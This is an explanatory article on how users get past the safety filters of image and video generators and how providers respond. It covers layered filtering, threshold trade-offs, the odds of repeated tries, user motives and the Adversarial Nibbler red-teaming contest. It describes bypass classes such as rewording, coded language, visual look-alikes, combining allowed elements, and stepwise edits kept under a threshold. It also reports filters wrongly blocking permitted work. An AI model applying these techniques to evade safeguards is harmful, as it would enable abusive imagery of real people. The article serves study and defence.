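# User-discovered bypasses of generative image and video safety filters, and how providers learn from them

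## How image and video filters work, and why rewording and remixing get past them

An image generator is an AI model that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. A video generator makes a short clip in the same way, often with sound. Most people use these models through a company's app or website, where they type a prompt and sometimes add a photograph of their own. They usually get a picture back, but sometimes they get a refusal, and occasionally they get a tamer picture than they asked for.

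An image or video generator refuses requests that break the content rules set by its provider, the company that runs it. OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, forbids categories such as sexual content, hate, gore, extremism and self-harm, as well as deceptive or sexual pictures of real people. No staff could read every request at the scale these tools have reached. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people were making 4 billion images a week with the company's tools in November 2026, up from the "more than 3 billion" reported two months earlier in its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

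Providers therefore rely on safety filters, which automatically block requests and generated pictures that break the rules. Many of these filters are classifiers, models trained to sort requests or pictures into allowed and forbidden. A product's safety stack is the full set of its filters, applied in order from the request to the finished picture.

Users find bypasses, which are ways of asking that get a forbidden picture or clip past the safety stack. They can look for them without technical skill by rewording or remixing. In rewording, the user describes forbidden content in words that the filter does not recognise as forbidden. In remixing, the user alters an existing picture, clip or prompt, whether their own or somebody else's.

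### A request on its way through ChatGPT Images

OpenAI describes its filters in system cards, which it publishes alongside a model to set out risks, safeguards and test results. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers the filters for the September 2026 version. OpenAI has since published a card for the next version, which is listed on its *Deployment safety* page.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of her brother and asks for a picture of him as a ship's captain. Before the request reaches the image model, a large language model (a model that processes and generates text) checks it against OpenAI's policy. If the language model flags a violation, the system refuses the request without passing it to the image model. OpenAI calls this an upstream refusal. Refusing at this stage uses the least computing power, because the system hasn't started generating a picture.

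A request that passes goes on to the image system, where OpenAI runs a second model as a monitor. OpenAI trained this multimodal monitor, which takes in pictures as well as text, to reason about the intent behind a prompt and the content policies. It checks everything that goes into the image model, in this case the brother's photograph and the sentence about the captain. The stack also analyses the two together, because an innocent photograph and an innocent-looking sentence can combine into a malicious edit. A violation at this point blocks generation.

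The image model then produces the picture, and the monitor also checks that before the user sees it. If the picture breaks the rules, the user gets nothing. This last check matters most for rewording because it applies to what the picture shows, however the user described it.

The image model itself does some of the filtering, though it is not listed as a layer. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI trained the model's thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws, to turn a forbidden request into a safe one and draw that. This accounts for the tamer pictures, and a user who gets one may not know that the system changed anything.

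Other safeguards apply before users make requests and afterward. OpenAI filters explicit material out of its training data and monitors how people use its models. It describes this monitoring in most detail for the misuse of biological knowledge, where automated systems and human reviewers check conversations and OpenAI suspends accounts in some cases of continuing misuse. A user whose bypass produces an image can therefore still lose their account later.

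OpenAI's two 2026 cards differ in ways that matter for remixing. In April, OpenAI described the first check as a set of safety classifiers and did not list a combined analysis of picture and prompt. By September, it had language models doing the first check, listed the combined analysis, and had added prompt intent to its description of the monitor. OpenAI gave no reasons for these changes, but they fit the product's growing use for editing pictures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) explained that the image model built into ChatGPT in March 2025 could already transform existing pictures, and each version since has made editing a larger part of what people do with it.

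### What changes for video

A video filter has far more to check than an image filter. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 frames, so an error rate that is tolerable for a single image may be too high for a clip. If a check wrongly stopped one harmless frame in 10,000, and errors on different frames were unrelated, it would wrongly stop about 2.4% of harmless ten-second clips. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike and their errors are correlated, but a provider still cannot use its image settings unchanged for video.

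Motion adds meaning that no single frame shows. A raised hand beside a face may be the start of a wave or a slap, and only the order of the frames shows which. Sound also adds meaning, since a scene that looks harmless can include forbidden speech.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), written for a video generator that also produced dialogue and sound effects, describes how one provider dealt with this. Classifiers checked the prompt before generation, and afterwards OpenAI checked the frames, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. Because the description covers the whole clip, it can in principle capture an action spread over many frames. However, its accuracy depends on the model that wrote it, and a transcript leaves out tone of voice, music and noises. OpenAI did not state how many frames of each clip it scanned.

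When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it also barred users from starting with an existing video and restricted uploads of pictures that showed a photorealistic person. It blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameo. Limits like these rule out whole kinds of remixing without needing a classifier to assess each case, but they also block a good deal of harmless use.

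The card no longer describes a current product, because OpenAI withdrew Sora on 26 April 2026, according to the notice at the top of its *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that rivals xAI and Google continued with video generation. Anyone who filters video still has to deal with frames, motion and sound.

### Missed violations and false blocks

A filter can make two kinds of error. A missed violation, or false negative, is forbidden content that the filter lets through. A false block, or false positive, is permitted content that the filter stops. Every bypass ends in a missed violation, but a missed violation can also occur when the user wasn't trying to get forbidden content.

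Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. A classifier gives each picture a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to break a rule, and the provider chooses a threshold above which the system blocks. A low threshold stops almost everything forbidden, but also a lot that is permitted. Raising the threshold blocks fewer permitted pictures but lets more forbidden ones through.

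To illustrate this with numbers without describing anything harmful, suppose a provider forbids its generator to draw clowns. Out of 10,000 finished pictures, 100 show clowns and 9,900 do not. The figures below are made up, but their pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Clowns stopped | Clowns missed | Permitted pictures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (lenient) | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 198 |
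| 0.2 (strict) | 99 | 1 | 990 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 15 more clowns but adds 178 false blocks, about 12 for each clown. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only 4 more clowns and adds 792 false blocks, nearly 200 for each. Catching the last few violations causes so many false blocks because these violations look most like permitted pictures.

In the middle row, the classifier correctly allows 98% of permitted pictures, yet two thirds of the pictures it blocks are permitted ones. Forbidden pictures are rare, so even a small error rate among the many permitted ones produces more wrong blocks than correct ones. On a service that makes 4 billion images a week, a false-block rate of 0.1% would stop 4 million permitted pictures a week.

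Adding layers does not remove the trade-off, because if any layer can block a picture, each new one catches some violations that the others missed but also adds false blocks. A second layer helps less when it misses the same pictures as the first. If one check misses 20% of clowns, another misses 10%, and their errors are unrelated, only 2% get past both. If the second check misses only pictures that the first also misses, 10% get past both, and the first check adds nothing. Real stacks fall between these two cases. In OpenAI's April 2026 test, its prompt and image layers together missed 3.9% of forbidden pictures, compared with the 2.9% expected if their errors were unrelated.

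A provider can set different thresholds depending on who the user is and where the output will appear. With Sora 2, OpenAI was stricter towards users who might be under 18 and towards clips that would appear in the public feed. It also published figures for both missed forbidden clips and blocked harmless ones, whereas the card for Images 2.5 has no figure for false blocks. Of all the categories tested for Sora 2, self-harm had the highest share of forbidden clips caught (99.7%) and the lowest share of harmless clips let through (94.6%). A strict threshold would produce that pattern, but a harder set of harmless test clips could too.

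Without such figures, outsiders have only anecdotes about overblocking. In a post on OpenAI's community forum titled *Image Generation Mistakenly Flags 90% of all images as "Inappropriate"*, one developer complained that most of the pictures ChatGPT had made for an app could not be selected afterwards. They included harmless subjects such as burgers, fries and a map. The developer was guessing at the cause, and one post cannot show how common the problem is.

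Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a classifier whose scores separate clowns from everything else more cleanly.

### Why filters fail: the forbidden clown

The clown rule also shows why a good classifier is hard to build. The crudest filter blocks any prompt containing the word "clown", but a user can get the same picture by asking for a man with a white-painted face, a red ball for a nose and enormous shoes. Blocking more words helps only a little, because the ways to describe a picture are practically unlimited. It can also block unrelated requests. Blocking "red nose", for example, would affect prompts about reindeer and people with colds.

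A language model does much better than a word list here because it can infer that the man with the big shoes is a clown, which is presumably part of why OpenAI now uses one for its first check. But providers also work to make generators follow loose and indirect requests, because customers want that, and each improvement adds to the descriptions that can produce a clown. Rewording works when the generator can draw a clown from a description that the filter doesn't recognise as one.

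A prompt can produce a clown without describing one. A request for a group portrait of a travelling circus in 1925 may well put a clown in the back row, because the generator was trained on pictures with clowns in such places. Researchers call a prompt that looks harmless but yields a harmful picture an implicitly adversarial prompt, although the user may not have intended that result. A check on the prompt has almost nothing to detect in these cases, so the harmful content has to be caught by the check on the finished picture.

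That check is difficult too, because somebody has to decide what counts as a clown. Jesters, mimes and children with face paint all share features with clowns. Even with a longer definition, two careful people will disagree about some pictures, and a classifier trained on people's judgements reproduces that disagreement. Real rules are harder to apply, because many depend on consent, intent or context, which are not visible in the picture. OpenAI acknowledged this problem with deceptive video, some of which it called "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

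Permitted parts can also combine into a forbidden whole. If a filter is meant to block clowns but checks face paint, an orange wig, braces and striped trousers separately, it finds nothing to stop, because each is allowed. The same can happen with a picture and a prompt. A user might upload a photograph of a man standing in front of a striped tent and ask to see him dressed for work. The photograph breaks no rule, and the prompt could be about an accountant. Only the two together give reason to expect a clown, and combined analysis of picture and prompt is meant to catch such cases.

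Remixing spreads the combination over several requests. The user starts from an ordinary portrait and changes one feature at a time. A filter that judges only the requested change passes every step, because no step asks for a clown. Checking the whole picture after each step is a much stronger defence, since the entire clown is in view by the end, but a user can still stop just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the picture's score climbs from 0.1 to 0.2, then to 0.35, then to 0.48. A user who stops there has a picture that most people would call a clown, and no request has been refused. If the next change is refused, the user has learned roughly where the threshold is and can go back a step.

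The products are designed for this kind of editing. OpenAI advertised Images 2.5 as better at changing only what the user asked for, and promised that each new edit "builds on the work you've already done". The same release let users share a picture together with its prompt, so that others could add their own photographs and details. A filter has to judge each reuse afresh, because a prompt that was harmless with one person's photograph may not be harmless with another's. A small change to the prompt can also greatly change the result. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) reported that in June 2026 professional testers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, got violent and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT by slightly altering a widely shared joke prompt.

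Many of these failures happen because the checks share too little context, so each can be right about the material it covers while the system as a whole gets the case wrong. A prompt check runs before there is an image to examine. A check on the finished image may ignore the conversation that led to it, and a check on video frames may run separately from the check on the soundtrack. If a user saves a half-altered portrait and uploads it in a new conversation, or sends it to a friend who uploads it, the system treats it as an ordinary photograph because it has no record of the earlier edits.

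Providers could give every check access to all the available context, but that takes more computing time on every request, including the vast majority that are harmless. It also means keeping and consulting more of what people have said and uploaded. And it can block more harmless requests, since what a user wrote an hour ago may have nothing to do with the picture they want now.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

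A filter does not have to be bad for a persistent user to get past it. Let p be the chance that a single try gets a forbidden picture through. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance that all of n tries fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In OpenAI's September 2026 test, about 1% of the prompts written to provoke forbidden pictures ended with one getting through. If each try succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is just under 10% after ten tries, about 50% after 69, and 95% after 299. Cutting p to 0.1% multiplies the effort by about ten, so an even chance takes 693 tries. A better filter therefore delays a bypass, and how much the delay helps depends on how many tries a person is willing and able to make.

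The formula assumes that p is the same on every try and that no result affects another. This is reasonable for the check on the finished picture, because image generators use some randomness and produce a different picture each time from the same prompt. It is much less reasonable for the check on the prompt, which tends to treat the same words the same way each time.

Suppose there are 100 ways to word the request for a clown, and the filter always blocks 99 of them and always passes one. A randomly chosen wording has a 1% chance of passing, as before. Repeating that wording 69 times leaves the chance at 1%, but trying 69 different wordings raises it to 69%. This is why determined users reword a request instead of resubmitting it unchanged.

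Users also learn from refusals and from pictures that are nearly what they wanted. If someone adjusts their requests after each result, p rises and the formula's result is too low. Providers can cap n for any one person by limiting the number of requests or suspending an account after a run of refusals.

Limiting each person's attempts does little when many people are trying. Suppose a filter is a hundred times better, so that p is 0.01%, and 10,000 people each make one casual attempt. On the same assumptions, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and with ten attempts each, success is all but certain. Sharing a successful wording matters more than the first success, because the wording may well work again and other people can build on it.

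The expected number of successes in a crowd is the number of tries multiplied by the average p, whether or not the tries are independent. For illustration, if one in a million of the 4 billion images OpenAI's service generates each week were a missed violation, there would be 4,000 a week. Nobody has published the real rate. Multiplying 4 billion by the 1% from OpenAI's test would be wrong, because the test consisted entirely of prompts designed to cause trouble, and OpenAI warns that its figures do not represent ordinary traffic.

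### Who is trying

People who try to get past a filter want different things, and p and n mean different things for them.

Curious users want to see what will happen. They may have read about a trick or wonder why an odd request failed. Most give up after a few tries, but there are so many of them that together they can find what no single person would. They also like to share what they find.

Other users reword a request because of a false block, meaning that the filter refused a picture the provider's rules allow. If the new wording works, this is not a bypass, because the picture was permitted. But the user has practised the same skill, and the wording that worked may also get a forbidden picture past the filter.

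Abusers want the forbidden picture itself, such as a sexual image of someone they know, so they have a reason to keep trying after dozens of refusals and to open a new account when they lose the old one. They are also the least likely to tell the provider what worked.

Professional testers try to make a system fail so they can find its weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. Providers hire people to do this before a release. For Sora 2, OpenAI used outside testers from its Red Team Network and drew on their findings to adjust prompt filters, lists of blocked terms and classifier thresholds. Independent companies such as Mindgard test products that are already public. Testers keep records and report what they find, so one bypass they discover can be more useful to a provider than many that go unreported.

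These people are hard to tell apart in a provider's logs, because any of them might respond to a refusal by trying four variations on the same request. If the provider treats this pattern as abuse, it punishes customers whose requests its filter wrongly refused, but if it ignores the pattern, it misses one of the few signs that a determined abuser leaves before succeeding.

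## What users say about being blocked

A provider's logs record what people typed after a refusal, but not what they wanted. Researchers have tried to find out by questioning users and reading their posts. The broadest study, *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, University of Chicago, 2025), examined the written rules of 14 text and image generators, then what Reddit users said about encountering them.

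### The rules and the refusals

The researchers collected the rules between September and December 2024 from 44 web pages, including terms of service, help pages and community guidelines. All 14 products prohibited getting around their restrictions, and 12 made users liable for what the tool produced. The rules had much less on what users could do after a refusal. Only five products described a way to appeal without legal action, mostly for restricted accounts, and only three mentioned feedback on a questionable block. DreamStudio, an image generator, told users who disliked a blurred result to try again with a different prompt.

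For the second half of the study, the team searched seven Reddit forums for words such as "censor", "ban" and "filter". They kept 1,123 relevant posts and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments. The posts covered six products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, and 58 of the 130 came from forums devoted to image generators.

Users of all six products described filters stopping plainly malicious requests, and some were glad of it. But users of five also complained of false blocks. Midjourney blocked one person's prompt for a picture of a kitchen because it mentioned a cutting board. Gemini refused to draw a mother and child for another user until the request no longer mentioned the child. Users of all six complained that the filter ignored the purpose of the work, so that violence in a fantasy or horror story counted against them.

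"Five of the six" counts the products that drew complaints, so it doesn't show how often false blocks happened. A search for "censor" will also mostly find posts by people who feel censored. The posts date from October 2024 or earlier, and blocks triggered by a single word should be rarer where a language model now reads the whole request, as in ChatGPT.

The guesswork users described is probably less out of date. Many got only a generic notice that they had broken a rule, so they guessed at the reason. Some believed there was a secret list of words, some suspected the developers of personal bias, and one thought ChatGPT was stricter with friends who kept trying to break it. Others thought a harmless prompt had, by bad luck, produced a picture that broke a rule, which is a fair description of how the check on the finished picture works.

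Asking the chatbot why an image was blocked rarely helped. When the filter removed one of four pencil sketches of foxes, ChatGPT replied that it didn't know why, and other users got explanations that made no sense. One person complained of having to redo a message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter, which used up their limited message allowance. Another became so wary of warnings that they stopped using the image generator.

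### Whose work gets blocked

Filters block some kinds of legitimate work more than others. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists unlimited use of DALL-E 3, then OpenAI's image model, during five weeks of workshops in 2024. The researchers logged all 2,092 prompts, of which DALL-E 3 rejected 401 (19%).

The artists had particular trouble generating images of women's bodies, sexuality and criticism of the police. One wanted a female sphinx in the style of a nineteenth-century painter, but a filter blocked it, apparently because of bare breasts. Another found that adding women to almost any scene led to more refusals. A third struggled to get pictures of protesters being arrested. When the researchers modelled which words were associated with rejection, words for the police ranked near the top, along with "erotic".

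The 19% is not a false-block rate. Several participants enjoyed trying to break the model, some of the rejected pictures may well have broken the rules, and there was no comparison group of other artists. The logs do provide a record of actual refusals, which forum posts can't.

Systematic tests don't depend on which users choose to complain. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), a study of image systems from OpenAI and Google, reports far more blocks on political prompts about countries such as China and Russia than on equivalent prompts about Western countries. *OVERT* (2025) is a standard test set of 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones. Testers can use it to measure how often the same generator blocks harmless prompts and how often it allows unsafe ones. Because the prompts are synthetic, the results can show how cautious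 a generator is but not which people that caution harms most.

These findings are not enough to rank the affected groups. There is little evidence on health educators, though they are an obvious group to study because they need pictures of bodies. Gao and colleagues found complaints about blocked educational material but did not establish who was making the material.

### What Grok users told the government

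In 2026, some users complained about filters to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection. *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (Novak, 2026) published complaints that the news site Gizmodo had obtained about Grok, an xAI chatbot that also makes images and videos. The FTC had 873 complaints that mentioned Grok and released 153 of them. Many were about cancelling a subscription or reaching usage limits.

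Complaints of too much filtering are mixed, and some evidently come from people the filters are meant to stop. In May 2026, a subscriber in Minnesota wrote that Grok had begun to block nearly every video request. When they resubmitted unchanged pictures and prompts that had worked in earlier weeks, all of them failed. This suggests that xAI had tightened its filter, but it can't show whether the new blocks were mistakes, because the complaint doesn't describe the pictures. A writer in New Jersey objected that Grok refused to write a kidnapping into a story and lectured them on morality. A complainant in Texas insisted that they never wanted to abuse anything, but wanted no filtering at all when making explicit deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures or videos that usually show real people.

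One person had the opposite complaint, that Grok had produced disturbing pictures and videos "without prompt", including a child being harmed and the user naked. If that is accurate, the filter missed violations that nobody had asked for.

User complaints are a poor way to compare false blocks with missed violations. People notice at once when a filter wrongly blocks their request, but someone who receives a prohibited image may be pleased with it, and the person it depicts may never see it. Outside counts of Grok's output are a better guide to how much prohibited content it let through.

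The FTC does not check each complaint either. It uses them to spot trends and decide where to investigate, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, which covers an earlier batch of about 200 complaints against several AI companies. None of the nine excerpts FedScoop printed was about a refused image request.

### Why people reword

A British survey from June and July 2024 covered people who hadn't volunteered a complaint. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, questioned 906 adults who used chatbots at least once a week. Most said a chatbot had never refused them anything. Of the 351 who had met a refusal, 231 (about two in three) had tried to get the refused output anyway. They could choose more than one reason, and about half chose each of the three offered: entertainment, testing the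 tool's limits, and getting specific information.

The survey covered chatbots in general, so the proportions may not hold for images, but it suggests that users commonly try again after a refusal. They talk about it less often. In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), ChatGPT jailbreaks (attempts to get past a chatbot's restrictions) and persona role-play together made up 1.7% of the AI discussion in online creative communities.

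Many people reword a blocked request because they think it is legitimate. One of Grosse and Ebert's respondents was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure the chatbot had misread a harmless question. Such users are sometimes wrong about the rules, and then a successful rewording is a bypass even though they meant no harm.

Users may try to bypass a filter out of curiosity, even if it hasn't blocked a project of theirs. Most of the artists Taylor and colleagues studied seemed more interested in testing or breaking the models than in using them for their art. Humour is harder to interpret as a motive, because a user who claims to be joking may want a silly picture or may be excusing a cruel one.

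Other people want sexual pictures of invented adults. Some Reddit users in the Chicago study argued that nudity should be acceptable in art that isn't photorealistic. These pictures victimize no real person, and providers differ on whether to allow them. Where a provider forbids them, someone who rewords the request probably knows the rule and disagrees with it.

Users volunteer less about abusing real people than about any other motive. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten Australians who had made, shared or threatened to make or share sexual deepfakes of someone without consent, as well as 15 victims. A recruitment company found the participants by writing to people on its database, but the number of invitations it sent is unknown. The ten perpetrators are not a representative sample.

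*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) reports that the perpetrators' reasons included curiosity and experimentation, and that some said they were joking. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) draws on wider research and adds money, power, revenge and the wish to silence victims. People explaining their own conduct have an incentive to give the milder motives, so a provider can't treat "just curious" or "only joking" as a sign that a request was harmless.

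People are slightly more willing to admit abuse anonymously. In an earlier survey that Flynn and colleagues cite, about 8% of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share digitally altered nude or sexual images of someone. Otherwise, abuse tends to come to light through victims, police and courts. In July 2026, xAI sued a Grok user whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent. *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that xAI also claimed in a court filing to have helped get at least 244 users arrested. Court papers reflect the interests of whoever files them. xAI's complaint called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", which puts the responsibility on the user.

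### How much a refusal should explain

When a refusal gives no reason, the cause might be a word, an uploaded photograph, the combination of the two, or something the generator drew. The user can find out only by changing something or trying again. In Taylor and colleagues' logs, 1,499 of the 2,092 attempts used a prompt that appeared more than once, although some of those repeats were no doubt attempts to get a better picture. One artist noticed that the same words could succeed and then fail, and another guessed in reply that the system was checking the picture instead of the prompt. Because the refusals didn't explain what was wrong, others learned to get past the filter by swapping in synonyms or referring to their subject indirectly.

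Gao and colleagues want providers to say at which stage they stopped a request and which rule it may have broken, and to publish any list of banned words. The argument against this is that abusers read the same messages. If a provider forbids clowns and its refusal mentions the red nose, an honest user can see what went wrong, but anyone determined to get a clown can use the same explanation to work out what to change.

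The risk of explaining a block depends on what the message reveals. If it names the rule, such as "we don't allow pictures of clowns", an abuser learns almost nothing beyond the published policy, while someone who only wanted a jester learns enough to fix the request. Naming the word or feature that triggered the block is much riskier. Naming the stage at which the block occurred is too, because users then know whether to reword the prompt or retry it unchanged. Someone willing to make dozens of attempts will soon work out these details even if the message is vague, but the vagueness slows them down. There is therefore a strong case for naming the rule but a weak one for publishing the triggers.

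An explanation also has to be true. If a chatbot invents a reason for the block, honest users will try to fix the wrong thing, so the message has to come from the check that stopped the request.

Experiments with text chatbots suggest that better wording has limited benefits. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine harmless or malicious motives for a request and then rate the answer. Participants rated flat refusals poorly. Answers that gave general information but left out anything usable cut negative reactions by more than half. But participants liked full compliance best, even when they were given a malicious motive. A provider that judged its filters only by user satisfaction would therefore score better when they missed violations.

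The nearest equivalent for images is the tamer picture that some generators produce instead of a refusal. An abuser learns less about the filter from it than from an explicit block, but an honest user may be left wondering why the picture came out wrong.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people each judge 18 chatbot responses. Adding a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. The chatbot refused because it lacked reliable information, not because of a safety rule. If the result carries over to image filters, explanations won't satisfy people who are often blocked by mistake, and a provider would have to reduce false blocks, at the risk of missing more violations.

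Both experiments measured what people thought of a refusal, but not what they did next. To settle the dispute, a provider would need to randomly assign users different refusal messages and compare how many gave up, how many reworded a permitted request, and how many got a forbidden picture past the filter.

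## What organised public testing found

Organised public testing gives better evidence of what gets past safety filters than users' complaints do. The organisers invite people to make an image generator fail, save each prompt with the images it produced, and have someone else check the results.

Public testing of this kind began with Adversarial Nibbler, a contest that researchers from Google, Harvard and several other institutions opened in July 2023. The paper *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which ran until 10 October 2023. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, so its failure rates no longer describe current models. But researchers still use its prompts and ratings, and later projects either copied its design or tried to correct it.

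### How the contest worked

A volunteer typed a prompt into a web page and received up to 12 pictures from five models: OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone can download. The page shuffled the pictures and hid the models' names so that a model's reputation could not influence volunteers. If a picture looked harmful, the volunteer selected it and answered four questions: what trick the prompt used, how they would describe the picture in plain words, what kind of harm it was, and which group of people it targeted. The page also saved prompts that led to no submission.

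The organisers designed the scoring to reward implicitly adversarial prompts, which look harmless but produce unsafe pictures. Five trained raters judged each submission, and the volunteer earned 0.2 points for each rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe.

A "creativity" multiplier rewarded variety with bonuses totalling up to 0.85. Volunteers could earn bonuses of 0.05 each for ranking near the top in the range of tricks, harms and targeted groups they covered. They could also earn 0.1 for prompts that differed widely in meaning, 0.1 for plain descriptions of the pictures that did the same, and 0.5 if fewer than 5% of their prompts were near-copies of one another. Only 25 people submitted the five different prompts needed to qualify for the larger bonuses, and 12 earned the 0.5 bonus.

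The rewards were a place on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish at an academic workshop. The organisers advertised on social media and ran six college hackathons. 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 submitted something. Half of the 214 tried seven prompts or fewer. Website statistics suggest about 70% of the participants were in North America or Europe and almost none in Africa.

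Because taking part meant looking at disturbing pictures, the organisers urged volunteers to set their own limits on what they explored, linked to advice on coping with traumatic images, and gave them a contact address. They thought it unethical to make volunteers check each other's submissions, the usual practice on the platform that hosted the contest, so they hired 14 professional raters with access to support. The raters' screens blurred each picture until they chose to see it. The organisers knew that this group was probably less varied than the volunteers. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), the paper that announced the contest, they promised to publish the raters' individual verdicts without fixing a single definition of "safe", and to give the pictures only to researchers who asked.

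### What the volunteers sent in

The volunteers submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs. The table shows the volunteers' labels alongside the raters' labels. A pair can count under several harms, and the raters' columns cover all pairs, regardless of how the volunteers labelled them.

| Harm | Pairs volunteers reported | Pairs where at least one rater saw it | Pairs where at least three raters saw it |
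|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 278 | 38 |

Volunteers reported no concrete trick for half of the submissions (754). This result matters most for ordinary users because it suggests that people can get a harmful picture without disguising anything. But the same option on the form also covered cases where the volunteer could not tell why the model had failed, and everyone in the contest was looking for failures. Only 342 pairs had at least three raters agree that there was no trick.

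The remaining submissions fall into classes of rewording, most of which can be illustrated with the rule against clowns. About 24% used sensitive terms, mostly names of nationalities, races or religions, which can lead a model to produce stereotypes. Another 14% relied on visual similarity, replacing something forbidden with something harmless that looks like it, such as a tomato for a clown's nose. About 11% combined ideas that are each allowed on their own, such as face paint and enormous shoes. Another 10% used coded language, slang or symbols that insiders understand, such as a circus term for one type of clown.

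Quaye and colleagues found more classes of bypass when they read the volunteers' own explanations. Negation worked because these older models often ignored the word "no", so a request for a circus ring with no clowns could produce an image with a clown. Vague prompts leave the model to fill in details with common associations, as when it adds a clown to a circus portrait. Double meanings work because the filter interprets a phrase in one sense and the generator in the other. Another class relies on gaps in cultural knowledge, as with a phrase that only members of one culture recognise as rude or a scene that breaks a religious taboo.

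The percentages for each class are much less reliable than the list of classes. Volunteers reported coded language in 147 pairs, but at least three raters saw it in 336. Volunteers reported unsafe combinations in 164 pairs, but three raters agreed on only one. One volunteer also supplied 566 of the pairs, about 37%, and tried some 7,161 prompts, more than half of the total. The researchers gave this person's prompts less weight when they analysed the wording, but the counts above evidently include all 566 pairs. The finding that half the submissions were "without a trick" could therefore owe a great deal to one person's habits. Providers can use the classes as a checklist for testing, but the percentages don't reliably show how people get past filters.

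### Why 407 reports of stereotyping shrank to 3

Quaye and colleagues suspect that the gap over stereotypes comes from differences in background. People's own experiences shape what they see as a stereotype, and the raters were a small pool of professionals.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this. The researchers recruited 637 people online, in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and about 32 people judged each of 1,000 pairs from the contest. Compared with this panel, the trained raters missed more when the harm was bias than when it was sex or violence, and two automatic classifiers also did badly on bias. Agreement within the panel was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

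However, the differences between groups were small. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57. Effects of that size can hardly explain a fall from 407 to 3. The two sets of raters also had different tasks. The professionals followed safety guidelines, while the panel rated how harmful they, or other people, would find the picture. The researchers had also chosen pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the study doesn't give an overall rate of missed stereotypes.

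A simpler cause may be that the volunteers saw more pictures at once. They looked at up to 12 and could notice when all of them showed the same kind of person, whereas a rater saw only one. Comparison was also common in *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which 45 students searched Stable Diffusion for harmful bias and 74% of their 164 reports compared the results of different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of Pakistani people until comparing them with pictures of Indian people, which were much better made.

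Like the raters, a filter that checks one picture at a time will miss this sort of harm. The contest's scoring also gave volunteers no credit for finding stereotypes that the raters could not see.

### Checking the words and checking the picture

The contest also allowed a direct comparison of prompt and image classifiers. Quaye and colleagues ran five proprietary classifiers on every submitted prompt and seven on every image, and counted an item as caught if any classifier flagged it. The raters had judged 47.6% of the prompts unsafe, and the text classifiers caught 31% of those. The raters had judged 70.5% of the images unsafe, and the image classifiers caught 86% of those.

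The researchers repeated the exercise with three classifiers that anyone can use.

| Classifier | Unsafe items caught | Safe items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary text classifiers | 31% | 16% |
| Perspective API (toxic comments) | under 1% | 0% |
| Open classifier for inappropriate text | 61% | 48% |
| Proprietary image classifiers | 86% | 13% |
| Stable Diffusion's own picture checker | 40% | 4% |

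The open text classifier caught more unsafe prompts than the other filters, but it also flagged nearly half of the safe ones, too many for use in a product. Perspective API detects insults and threats in online comments, but a prompt can produce an unsafe image without containing either. Stable Diffusion's checker mainly detects sexual content, so it predictably passed most of the violent content.

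In the same paper, human raters judged about 1,073 pictures unsafe. The text classifiers had flagged the prompts behind only 20% of them. Text classifiers that always agreed with the raters would have flagged the prompts behind 56% of them, because the raters thought the prompts for the other 44% were harmless. So even a prompt check with human judgement would have stopped fewer of these pictures than the imperfect image classifiers did.

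The class of rewording made a large difference. The figures below cover pairs in which at least two raters recognised the class.

| Class of rewording | Unsafe prompts caught | Unsafe pictures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Coded language | 9% | 99% |
| Visual similarity | 34% | 76% |
| Sensitive terms | 55% | 67% |

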